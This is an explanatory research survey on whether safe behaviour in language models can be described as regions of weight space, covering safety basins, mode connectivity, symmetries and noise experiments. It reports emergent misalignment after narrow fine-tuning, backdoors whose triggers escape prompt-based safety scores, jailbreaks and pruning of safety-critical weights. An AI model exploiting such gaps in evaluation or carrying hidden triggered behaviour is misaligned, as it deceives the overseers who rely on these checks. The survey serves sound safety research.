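# Can behavioural safety properties be characterized as regions of weight space?

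## What it means for a safety property to be a region of weight space

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds by, and training adjusts them. For a given architecture, a list of seven billion numbers fully specifies a language model with seven billion weights. That list is a point in a space with seven billion dimensions. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) defines weight space as the set of all possible weight values, so each point in it is one model. Some of these models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, some comply, and the great majority produce noise. If the well-behaved models occupy a region that researchers can locate and describe, a developer could check a model, or monitor a training run, by looking at where the weights are. The alternative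 is to test the model with questions, which may not include the ones that would reveal unsafe behaviour.

Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, or task vector, which points from the starting model to the fine-tuned one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and restricts this vector. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the inner dimension of B and A) of 32, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The result is still a point in the full weight space, but training can reach far fewer points.

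### Two meanings of "region"

The literature uses the word "region" for two different objects. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) use it to mean a set of models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 120 million weights, many times on each of a dozen text-classification datasets, then grouped the resulting models by the angles between their weight differences. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. Models at points between the trained ones performed comparably to them or better.

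Other researchers use "region" to mean part of a single model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reports "safety-critical regions" that make up about 3% of the weights in Llama2-chat models. Removing them destroys safe behaviour but leaves the model useful. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that there is no agreed unit, since some methods pick out single weights and others pick out neurons, whole layers or entries of LoRA matrices. A set of models is a set of points in weight space, whereas a subset of the weights is a choice of coordinates. A newcomer could easily take the two for rival accounts of the same thing, especially when a paper mentions both within two sentences, as *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) does. Here "region" always means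 a set of models, and the subset of weights is called "safety-critical weights".

The two ideas would coincide in one idealised case. If safe behaviour depended only on 3% of the weights, the safe region would be a kind of cylinder, bounded in those coordinates and unbounded in all the others. Real models are not like this, because scrambling the remaining 97% would leave the model unable to understand a request, and therefore unable to refuse it.

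### The threshold set

Getting from a behaviour to a set of models takes a number. Let s(θ) be a behavioural score for the model with weights θ, for instance the share of harmful requests that it answers, and let c be the cut-off. The safe set is then

{ θ : s(θ) < c }.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured a score of this kind, S(θ + αd), as they moved the weights a distance α along a direction d. Around each of four safety-trained open models, they found a neighbourhood, which they named a safety basin, where random changes to the weights left the score nearly constant. Safety dropped abruptly outside it. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin as a threshold set on a two-dimensional slice of weight space with random axes. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, require the set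 to be connected to the safety-trained model at its centre, and do not restrict it to a slice.

The set depends on everything that goes into s, including the prompts, the judge and the cut-off. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have judge models grade each response from 0 to 100 and count it as misaligned if it scores below 30. They take this convention from earlier work and warn that measured rates can depend on it. Across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can have very different profiles over eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. A threshold on the overall rate would put such models in the same region despite these differences.

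When a model samples its outputs at random, the threshold set is a region, or several, almost by default. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a number called a logit. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer with smooth activation functions, the internal state behind the logits is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that it has no jumps or kinks. The logits are a linear function of that state. Sampling converts them to probabilities by the softmax formula, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) writes as

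P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. For T above zero this step is smooth as well. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With a cap on length there are finitely many possible responses, and the expected score is the sum of the judge's verdicts on them, each weighted by its probability. A finite sum of continuous functions is continuous, so s is continuous in θ.

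Suppose s(θ) = 0.03 and c = 0.05. By continuity, every model in some small ball around θ also scores below 0.05. A set that contains a ball around each of its points is open, and every open set in weight space is a union of separate connected pieces, so safe models form regions. By the same argument, so do the models that mention Portugal in fewer than 5% of their answers, and the models that answer more than 90% of harmful requests. Because the argument holds whatever s measures, and allows balls with a radius as small as 10⁻³⁰ and any number of pieces, the bare statement that safety is a region has almost no content.

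Greedy decoding, in which the model always emits the token with the highest logit, breaks the continuity. Where two logits tie, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change which token is chosen, and the rest of the response then continues from different text. Near-ties are common. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats on identical hardware, so that only the rounding differed, and 49% to 100% of greedy outputs diverged, depending on the model and the benchmark. For one model, 19% of the answers to a set of school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports divergence on over 90% of examples in one 16-bit format but only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. These experiments perturb the arithmetic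 rather than the weights, but the mechanism is the same. This matters for the safety basin because Peng and colleagues used settings that amount to greedy decoding, on 80 prompts, so their measured score can only change in steps of 1.25 percentage points.

The claim is easy to repair, however. Unless tokens are exactly tied, a small enough change in the weights leaves every output token unchanged, so a greedy score is constant on open patches and changes only at the borders between them. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks, have additional borders. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that their output is generally discontinuous where two experts receive equal routing scores, and *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) locates the same discontinuity in the routing weights. In both cases the safe set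 still consists of open patches, plus perhaps some points on the borders, so the claim still holds but is as uninformative as before.

### Five requirements that give the claim content

A region worth looking for is thick in the directions that matter, connected, simple to describe, specific to safety rather than general competence, and recoverable from different data or a different starting model. Continuity guarantees none of these properties, and each kind of evidence has to be judged by how many of them it supports.

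The thickness of a region depends on the direction in which it is measured. Peng and colleagues give the cosine similarity of two random directions in n dimensions as √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random change to the weights is therefore nearly perpendicular to the path of any particular fine-tuning run. A region could be wide in nearly every random direction but very thin in the direction a developer or attacker will move the weights by fine-tuning.

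Connectedness determines whether the safe models form one family or many unrelated ones. Some separation is unavoidable because weight symmetries, such as reordering neurons, give every model many copies that behave identically elsewhere in weight space.

A description of a region counts as simple if checking whether a model's weights are in the region takes less work than testing the model. The formula { θ : s(θ) < c } is not simple, because it only restates the test. A box, which sets an allowed interval for each weight, is simple. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) use both kinds of description in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They define the "maximal safe set of weights" as all weight vectors for which every input in a set T gives an output in a set S. Computing that set directly is not straightforward, so they build boxes inside it.

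Specificity requires the boundary to separate models of similar competence that behave differently. If every weight in a language model is set to zero, all its logits are equal and it emits random tokens. It never explains how to build a bomb, so a judge that looks for harmful content would place it in the safe region. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases, like the one Peng and colleagues used, would count nearly every response as a successful attack and place it outside. Both results reflect the model's inability to write coherent text rather than its safety. Peng and colleagues did check for this problem, and report that their perturbed models still wrote fluently where the attack success rate was high.

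The region should recur partly because that would make it more useful. Gueta and colleagues found that their clusters depend on all the models sharing one base model. If the same holds for safety, a map of the weights around one model may not help with the next. Li and colleagues similarly ask that different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same safety-critical weights.

### Measuring whether two models are connected

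The usual probe of connectedness is a straight line. Take two models of the same architecture, θ₁ and θ₂, and mix their weights as (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. Write L for the loss, the measure of error that training drives down. The loss barrier, in the form that Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, use for two models of roughly equal loss, is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max L((1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − ½ [L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)],

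with the maximum taken over λ. If B is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured classification error at 30 points along the line and treated a rise of under 2% as no barrier. A common variant, which *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses, subtracts the λ-weighted average of the two end losses at each point. The two versions agree when the ends have equal loss.

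A network with two weights and output w₂w₁x illustrates this. If it is trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, its loss is L = (1 − w₁w₂)². The models (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss and compute the same function, because the minus signs cancel. The midpoint between them, (0, 0), outputs 0 and has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Every other continuous path between them also reaches a loss of 1, because w₁ has to change sign and the output is 0 when w₁ = 0.

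The models (2, ½) and (½, 2) also have zero loss. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), with an output of 1.5625 and a loss of about 0.32, so there is a barrier here too. But the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins them, and the loss is zero everywhere on it. A barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't prove that two models lie in separate regions, which is why *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) defines mode connectivity along any continuous path. The height of the barrier is also a poor guide to whether they do. It is about 600 between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), which are on the same curve, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that it can be arbitrarily large in multi-layer regression networks.

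All of this concerns loss. Putting s in place of L gives a barrier in behaviour, which may look quite different.

### Why low training loss does not settle behaviour

Loss constrains a model's outputs on the inputs used to compute it, but can leave its outputs on other inputs unconstrained. Suppose a model outputs ax₁ + bx₂, and every training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 2. All models with a + b = 2 then have zero loss, and they form a straight line in weight space with no loss barrier between them. On the input (1, 0) they output a, which can be any number. For a language model, the training inputs might be programming tasks, and the other inputs might be all other requests.

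The standard example is emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same code was presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Models that learn to produce the same code can therefore behave very differently on other tasks.

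Ordinary training may use less of this freedom than the algebra allows. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that behaved clearly better elsewhere at the same or lower training loss, and in most of their comparisons, broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell. They tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so we don't know whether well-behaved solutions are rare or whether these schedules all lead to the same part of weight space.

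A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Any threshold set can miss a backdoor, because s is an average over a list of prompts. If the trigger is not on the list, a backdoored model and a clean one can have identical scores and lie in the same "safe" region. This can also happen without an attacker. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treatments for emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved in certain contexts. The definition that Wicker and colleagues use avoids this problem by requiring a safe output for every input in T. But someone has to specify T and S, which is manageable for small changes to an image and much harder for everything a person might type.

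## The mathematics of symmetry and connectivity

Because of weight symmetries, a safe region has to include many exact copies of each model in it. The number of copies and what lies between them limit the region's possible shapes. Nearly all the theorems and experiments on this subject concern loss, and most compare models that are equally good at the same task.

### Weights that compute the same function

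A hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the contributions of all the neurons, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged. A layer with n neurons has n! equivalent orderings. The language model Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 16,384 such neurons each, so the number of equivalent orderings of the whole model has about two million digits.

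Networks that use the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(z, 0), also have a continuous symmetry. For any positive c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Each network therefore belongs to a continuous family of networks that have different weights but compute the same function.

Attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, have further symmetries. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel, and reordering them doesn't change the output. A head compares tokens using a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which enter the computation only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ leaves that product unchanged. The same kind of symmetry applies to the head's value and output matrices. *Generalized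 Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) adds a symmetry of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and writes to. Rotating this vector doesn't change the output if the neighbouring matrices are adjusted to compensate. For mixture-of-experts models, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* identifies two more symmetries, which are reordering the experts and adding the same vector to every expert's routing weights.

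Some design choices remove symmetries. Many current language models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, which puts a rotation matrix between W_Q and W_Kᵀ. M must then commute with every such rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) works out which matrices do. By its formula, M has 128 free numbers in a head with 128 dimensions, compared with 16,384 without the rotations.

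### A two-neuron example

Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = a₁·relu(b₁x) + a₂·relu(b₂x).

With (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (1, 1, 1, −1), one neuron is active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones, and f(x) = |x|. Swapping the neurons gives (1, −1, 1, 1), which computes the same function. The midpoint of the two weight vectors is (1, 0, 1, 0), where f(x) = 0 for every x.

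Paths that avoid the midpoint also pass through high loss. On any continuous path between the two networks, b₁ goes from 1 to −1, so it equals zero somewhere. At that point f(x) = a₂·relu(b₂x), which is zero for all positive x or for all negative x. The output is then wrong by 1 at x = 1 or at x = −1, whatever a₂ and b₂ are. If the loss is the mean squared error on those two inputs, every path reaches a loss of at least ½. For any cut-off c between 0 and ½, the two networks therefore lie in separate pieces of the threshold set { θ : L(θ) < c }, although they compute the same function.

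Adding a third neuron, a₃·relu(b₃x), makes a path possible. Its outgoing weight, a₃, starts at zero, so the neuron initially contributes nothing to the output and can serve as a spare slot.

| Move | Neuron 1 (a, b) | Neuron 2 (a, b) | Neuron 3 (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Shift outgoing weight from neuron 1 to neuron 3 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Change b₁ from 1 to −1 | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
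| Shift outgoing weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Change b₂ from −1 to 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shift outgoing weight from neuron 3 to neuron 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Outgoing weight moves only between neurons with the same b, so their total contribution stays fixed, and b changes only in a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. The network therefore computes exactly |x| at every point along the path.

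### When sets of solutions are connected

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Suppose that the smallest network with zero loss has r neurons in its hidden layer, and that its weights are unique up to reordering. Its zero-loss weights are then r! isolated points. Adding one neuron joins these points into a single connected set, made up of 12 flat pieces for r = 2 and 60 for r = 3. In deeper networks, one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect the points.

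The proof requires smooth activation functions and excludes ReLU because of its rescaling symmetry. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) gives a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks trained on one-dimensional data with a penalty on large weights. In this setting, the set of optimal solutions is connected if an optimal network with the fewest active neurons has at least one inactive neuron.

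In linear networks, the zero-loss set can have separate components. For example, the curve w₁w₂ = 1 from earlier has two branches, one containing (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1). *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves that when a linear network has at least two neurons in each hidden layer, reordering those neurons can take a model from one component to another. All the minima are then connected up to permutation.

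A 2021 theorem by Nguyen, described in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, comes closest to a statement about regions. If some layer has at least n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of training examples, then the set { θ : L(θ) < c } of weights with training loss below c is connected for every c. Language models fall far short of this condition. The widest layers of Pythia-6.9B have 16,384 neurons, and the model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The theorem also covers only training loss, not behavioural scores.

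Connected sets of this kind may contain little variety in behaviour. Şimşek and colleagues show that their connected set includes every zero-loss network when the training data cover the whole input space. These networks all compute the same function, so moving along a path between them doesn't change behaviour. With less data, zero-loss networks can differ on inputs outside the training data, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the set contains them all.

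For networks of practical size, researchers look for paths numerically. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images to text. Their algorithm moves some layers part of the way towards the destination network, retrains until the loss falls below a threshold, and repeats. Moving all the layers at once failed, and some layers never quite reached the destination. Because the algorithm retrains at every step, the path is evidence of connection but doesn't give a simple description of the set it runs through.

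### The permutation conjecture

Straight paths would be more useful, because a set that contains the line between any two of its models is convex, and convex sets are much easier to describe. Kiss and colleagues trace the main hypothesis to Entezari and colleagues, who conjectured that networks trained from different random starting points become linearly mode connected once their neurons are in matching order. In symbols, for trained networks θ_A and θ_B there is a reordering π such that B(θ_A, π(θ_B)) ≈ 0. This is trivially true in the two-neuron example, where swapping the neurons back makes the weights identical, but it is an empirical claim for independently trained networks, which learn slightly different functions.

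Testing it means finding π among an enormous number of candidates. The best-known methods come from Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth and colleagues introduced in 2022. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching needs no data. For a layer with incoming weights W₁ and outgoing weights W₂, it looks for the permutation matrix P that maximises

⟨W₁ᴬ, P W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, W₂ᴮ Pᵀ⟩,

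where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds them up. For a single layer this is a standard assignment problem that a computer solves quickly. Matching all the layers jointly is NP-hard, so the algorithm adjusts one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Another method in the same family uses gradient descent to find the permutation that gives the mixed network the lowest loss.

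The results depend heavily on network width. Kiss and colleagues report that Git Re-Basin removed the barrier only in networks that were 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline and used a particular normalisation step, and that later work by Jordan and colleagues extended this to other kinds of normalisation. When Kiss and colleagues tested ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the barrier stayed large after matching at both the standard width and twice that width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that sufficiently wide networks are linearly connected without any reordering, provided that the mixed network's logits are rescaled by a constant factor before the loss is computed.

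Connecting trained networks in pairs does not show that they occupy one convex set up to symmetry. Network A might connect to B under one reordering and to C under another, while B and C, in those same orders, still have a barrier between them. Theus and colleagues cite an argument by Ito and colleagues that weight matching tends to carry over from pair to pair, whereas methods that minimise the loss of one mixture of two networks may overfit to that pair.

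### Curvature and the height of the barrier

Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derived an approximate formula for the barrier at each point of the line. Let Δ = θ₂ − θ₁, and let H₁ and H₂ be the Hessians at the two ends, which are matrices of second derivatives that measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the end of training the gradient is zero, so expanding the loss around θ₁ gives

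L(θ₁ + αΔ) ≈ L(θ₁) + ½α² ΔᵀH₁Δ.

Expanding around θ₂ gives L(θ₂) + ½(1−α)² ΔᵀH₂Δ for the same point. Weighting these two estimates by 1−α and α, adding them, and subtracting the weighted average of the end losses leaves

B(α) ≈ ½ α(1−α) Δᵀ[αH₁ + (1−α)H₂]Δ.

Only curvature along Δ matters, so two models can be far apart with almost no barrier between them if the loss is flat in the direction that separates them. For a given direction and curvature, halving the distance cuts the predicted barrier to a quarter.

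Singh and colleagues found that the formula gave roughly the right barrier height for ResNet-20 networks, even at considerable distances. But it can be badly wrong, because it leaves out terms of order |Δ|³ and above. One of their toy examples has a single weight θ and the loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1. The curvature at each minimum is 8 and the distance between them is 2, so the formula predicts a midpoint barrier of ⅛ × 8 × 4 = 4, whereas the true value is 1.

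They also measured how barriers depend on shared training. They partly trained one network, made two copies, and trained each copy further with the data in a different order. Copies made at the start had a wide barrier of high error between them. The barrier was lower for copies made after one or two passes through the data, and only a small one remained after 15 passes. Citing earlier work, they say the networks must share around 10% of total training for the error between them to be nearly flat.

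### Transformers before and after matching

Transformers that give nearly identical answers can have very large barriers between them when their neurons are not matched first. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to tell two classes of elliptic curves apart. Every pair of models agreed on more than 98.8% of test curves, yet none of the 1,225 pairs was linearly connected. The models were about 99% accurate, but accuracy at the worst point on the line between two models' weights was 44% on average, and just 11% for one pair. Since there are only two possible answers, the mixed model at that 11% point mostly gives the opposite answer to both of the models it came from. Konda did not try to align the neurons, so weight symmetries may account for all of these barriers.

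Theus and colleagues trained two six-layer language models in the style of GPT-2 and tested how far alignment could lower the barrier between them. The barrier was 4.35 with plain averaging, 4.04 with activation matching and 1.57 with weight matching. Their "learned matching" starts from the weight-matching solution and uses gradient descent to choose the symmetries that minimise the loss of mixed models near the midpoint. It lowered the barrier to 0.41, and to 0.00 for small image transformers. The improvement came almost entirely from refining the rotation of the residual stream, while the permutations barely changed. When the researchers restricted the residual stream to permutations, the language-model barrier stayed at 1.58, so the permutation conjecture in its original form is too narrow for transformers.

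These barriers are differences in log probability. A barrier of 4.35 means the mixed model typically assigns the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability that the original models do, and a barrier of 0.41 means it assigns about two-thirds.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to public models with up to seven billion weights, and transformed both models instead of holding one fixed. The search took about a day on four graphics processors for the larger models.

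| Pair of models | Barrier with plain averaging | Barrier after learned matching | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 style | 4.35 | 0.41 | Theus and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | Li and Shen |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | Li and Shen |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | Li and Shen |

The small numbers for Pythia need careful interpretation because the loss dips partway along the line between the two models. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is about 13 for both 6.9-billion-weight models, 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line, and 15.7 at the midpoint. The loss at the midpoint is 0.18 above the ends and 0.48 above that low point. Li and Shen tuned the alignment on WikiText, the same collection they used to measure perplexity, so part of the dip probably reflects adaptation to that text.

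Other abilities decline more. The original Pythia-1B answers 83.9% of questions correctly on a science test, and the matched mixture answers 64.4%. On a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy falls from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on WikiText does not yet imply that a model keeps its performance elsewhere. A behavioural safety score could fall in the same way while the loss barrier looks negligible.

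A high barrier after matching is not conclusive either, because a better search might lower it. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one, yet transforming both reduced the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18, purely because it made optimisation easier. Tran and colleagues report that whether linear connectivity appears in transformers also depends strongly on how the models encode position.

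Kiss and colleagues found that after two trained networks are aligned by matching, accuracy rises slightly near each end of the line between them before it drops towards the middle. For ResNet-20 at 16 times the standard width, mixing in 10% of the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same step towards an unaligned network lowered it by 0.07 points, and a step in a random direction had almost no effect. The gain grew to about 1.5 points after they deleted 95% of the weights. Training evidently stops short of the best nearby models in the low-loss set, and moving towards another trained network, once aligned, leads to slightly better ones. The perplexity dip in Pythia looks similar, but Kiss and colleagues aligned their networks without using data, so adaptation to a test text can't explain their result.

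### Regions across pretraining runs and within one

A simple region around one safe model, such as a box or a ball, will usually cover only a tiny share of that model's exact copies. A second model from a separate pretraining run could behave identically and still lie far outside it. Across such runs, a region can therefore be defined only up to symmetry. Researchers can align each new model with a reference model before comparing them, or they can work with quantities that symmetries leave unchanged, such as the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Symmetry-aware classifiers are also designed to take the second approach. For OLMo-7B, a barrier of 1.53 remains after alignment, so current alignment methods don't always bring two models into one low-loss region.

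Removing exact symmetries from an architecture can still leave approximate ones. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks in which some weights stay fixed at random values, so that neurons are no longer interchangeable. The inputs that reach a layer often vary in only a few directions, so a neuron that lacks one input can recover the same information from others that correlate with it. Two neurons can then trade roles with almost no effect on the network's outputs for that data. If the fixed weights are large compared with the trained ones, each neuron tends to keep the same role across training runs and models can be merged without first aligning their neurons, but the network can learn a narrower range of features.

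Approximate symmetries are also riskier for safety than exact ones. They preserve outputs on the data the network is given, but Bürgin and colleagues note that the resulting functions can differ substantially on other inputs. Treating such models as equivalent could put a safe model and an unsafe one in the same class.

Fine-tunes of one base model largely avoid the problem. Their neurons start in the same order, with the same scaling and the same rotation of the residual stream. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights a short distance, so the curvature formula predicts a low barrier unless the loss is steep in that direction. The experiments with copied networks support this, and Yao and colleagues likewise observe that linear connectivity typically requires either shared early training or alignment. Researchers can therefore subtract and average the weights of such models directly. Longer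 or more aggressive fine-tuning weakens this argument because it moves the weights further. LoRA's factors B and A have their own symmetry, since (BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible M, so a comparison should use the product BA.

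## Experiments that add noise to the weights

Researchers can explore the weight space around a single model without aligning its weights with another model's. They choose a direction d, change the weights from θ to θ + αd for a range of values of α, test each resulting model on the same prompts, and plot the behavioural score against α. With two directions, the weights become θ + αd₁ + βd₂ and the plot is a surface.

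### Choosing and scaling a direction

The usual choice is a random direction, with an independent number from a bell curve for every weight. Its scale needs care. Because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, the same noise could be negligible in one copy of a model and destructive in another. To reduce this problem, Peng and colleagues scale the noise in each layer to match the length of that layer's weights:

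d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖,

where i labels the layer. At α = 0.1, every layer changes by a tenth of its own length. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, which they revised for a 2026 conference, omit this step. In their experiments α is the standard deviation of the change to each weight, and a model with n weights moves a distance of about α√n. The widths that the two groups report are therefore not directly comparable.

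Random directions tend to give similar curves. Peng and colleagues found that an average over three directions was close to the average over eight. Chen and colleagues estimate, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged. They give a noise level of 0.01 for this result, but also report that the model's score is constant only up to 0.001, so the size of the region where the score stays constant is uncertain.

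A reliable statement about 90% of directions can still miss the ones that matter, because random changes are nearly perpendicular to any particular fine-tuning path. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 251, but typically only about 0.003 along any one direction fixed in advance. A slice of weight space also can't show whether two safe regions within it are connected outside it.

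### The safety basin and VISAGE

Peng and colleagues found the safety basin in Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They measured the attack success rate, the percentage of responses without a refusal phrase, on the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. The rate rose abruptly at the edge of the basin. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps along each axis, so they could locate the edge only to within about 0.05. The basin also appeared when they used a second set of prompts and when they scored responses with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe. It was wider for the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than for the 7-billion-weight version.

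To summarise a basin in one number, they propose VISAGE, the "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation":

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α, β, …)], subject to S < S_max.

Here S is the attack success rate, S_max is 100, and E is the average over values of α, β and so on drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. With Llama-2's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Llama-3 scored 90.40 and Llama-2 scored 85.32. Mistral scored 82.04 with its own default prompt. Vicuna scored lowest, though the paper lists its score as 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another.

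Taken literally, the condition S < S_max means that VISAGE can give the same score to models whose safe regions differ in width. For example, one model might have an attack success rate of 0 for |α| < 0.1 and 100 beyond, while another has a rate of 0 for |α| < 0.4 and 100 beyond. If the average leaves out the points where S = 100, as the formula states, both models score 100. If those points count as zero, the scores are 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work, which fits the literal reading. But a developer would want to know the width before changing the weights.

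They also present VISAGE as a way to predict how easily fine-tuning will break a model's safety, and test this on Llama-2 and Vicuna. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rates on all 520 requests were 85.2% for Llama-2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, they were 95.4% and 96.7%. The VISAGE scores rank the two models in the same order, but the differences are small, and with only two models the rankings would match by chance half the time.

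The basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Deleting the system prompt cut the VISAGE score of an older Mistral model from 74.11 to 20.78. Four of six jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get past a model's refusals, worked on the original Llama-2, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted them much better. For these prompts, the original model lies outside the safe set and some of its neighbours lie inside, probably because the attackers had tuned the prompts to its exact weights.

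### Loss of safety or general breakdown

A sharp edge is informative about safety only if the model still works beyond it. Peng and colleagues argue that it does. They tested Llama-2 on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found that scores changed gradually where safety had dropped abruptly. They conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety. However, their capability curves are hard to interpret, because the algebra score peaked at α = 0.2 and random noise of that size is unlikely to have made the model better at algebra.

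Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion and attribute the contrast to the scoring. They say Peng and colleagues measured capability through the probabilities the model gave to answers. Those probabilities change smoothly with the weights, whereas a score based on generated answers can stay flat at first and then fall. Chen and colleagues scored generated answers and found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety.

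Performance falls gradually at the edges of some of these basins. In Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 at α = 0.002, 0.80 at 0.003, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Such differences are harder to see in the plots because the researchers rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1.

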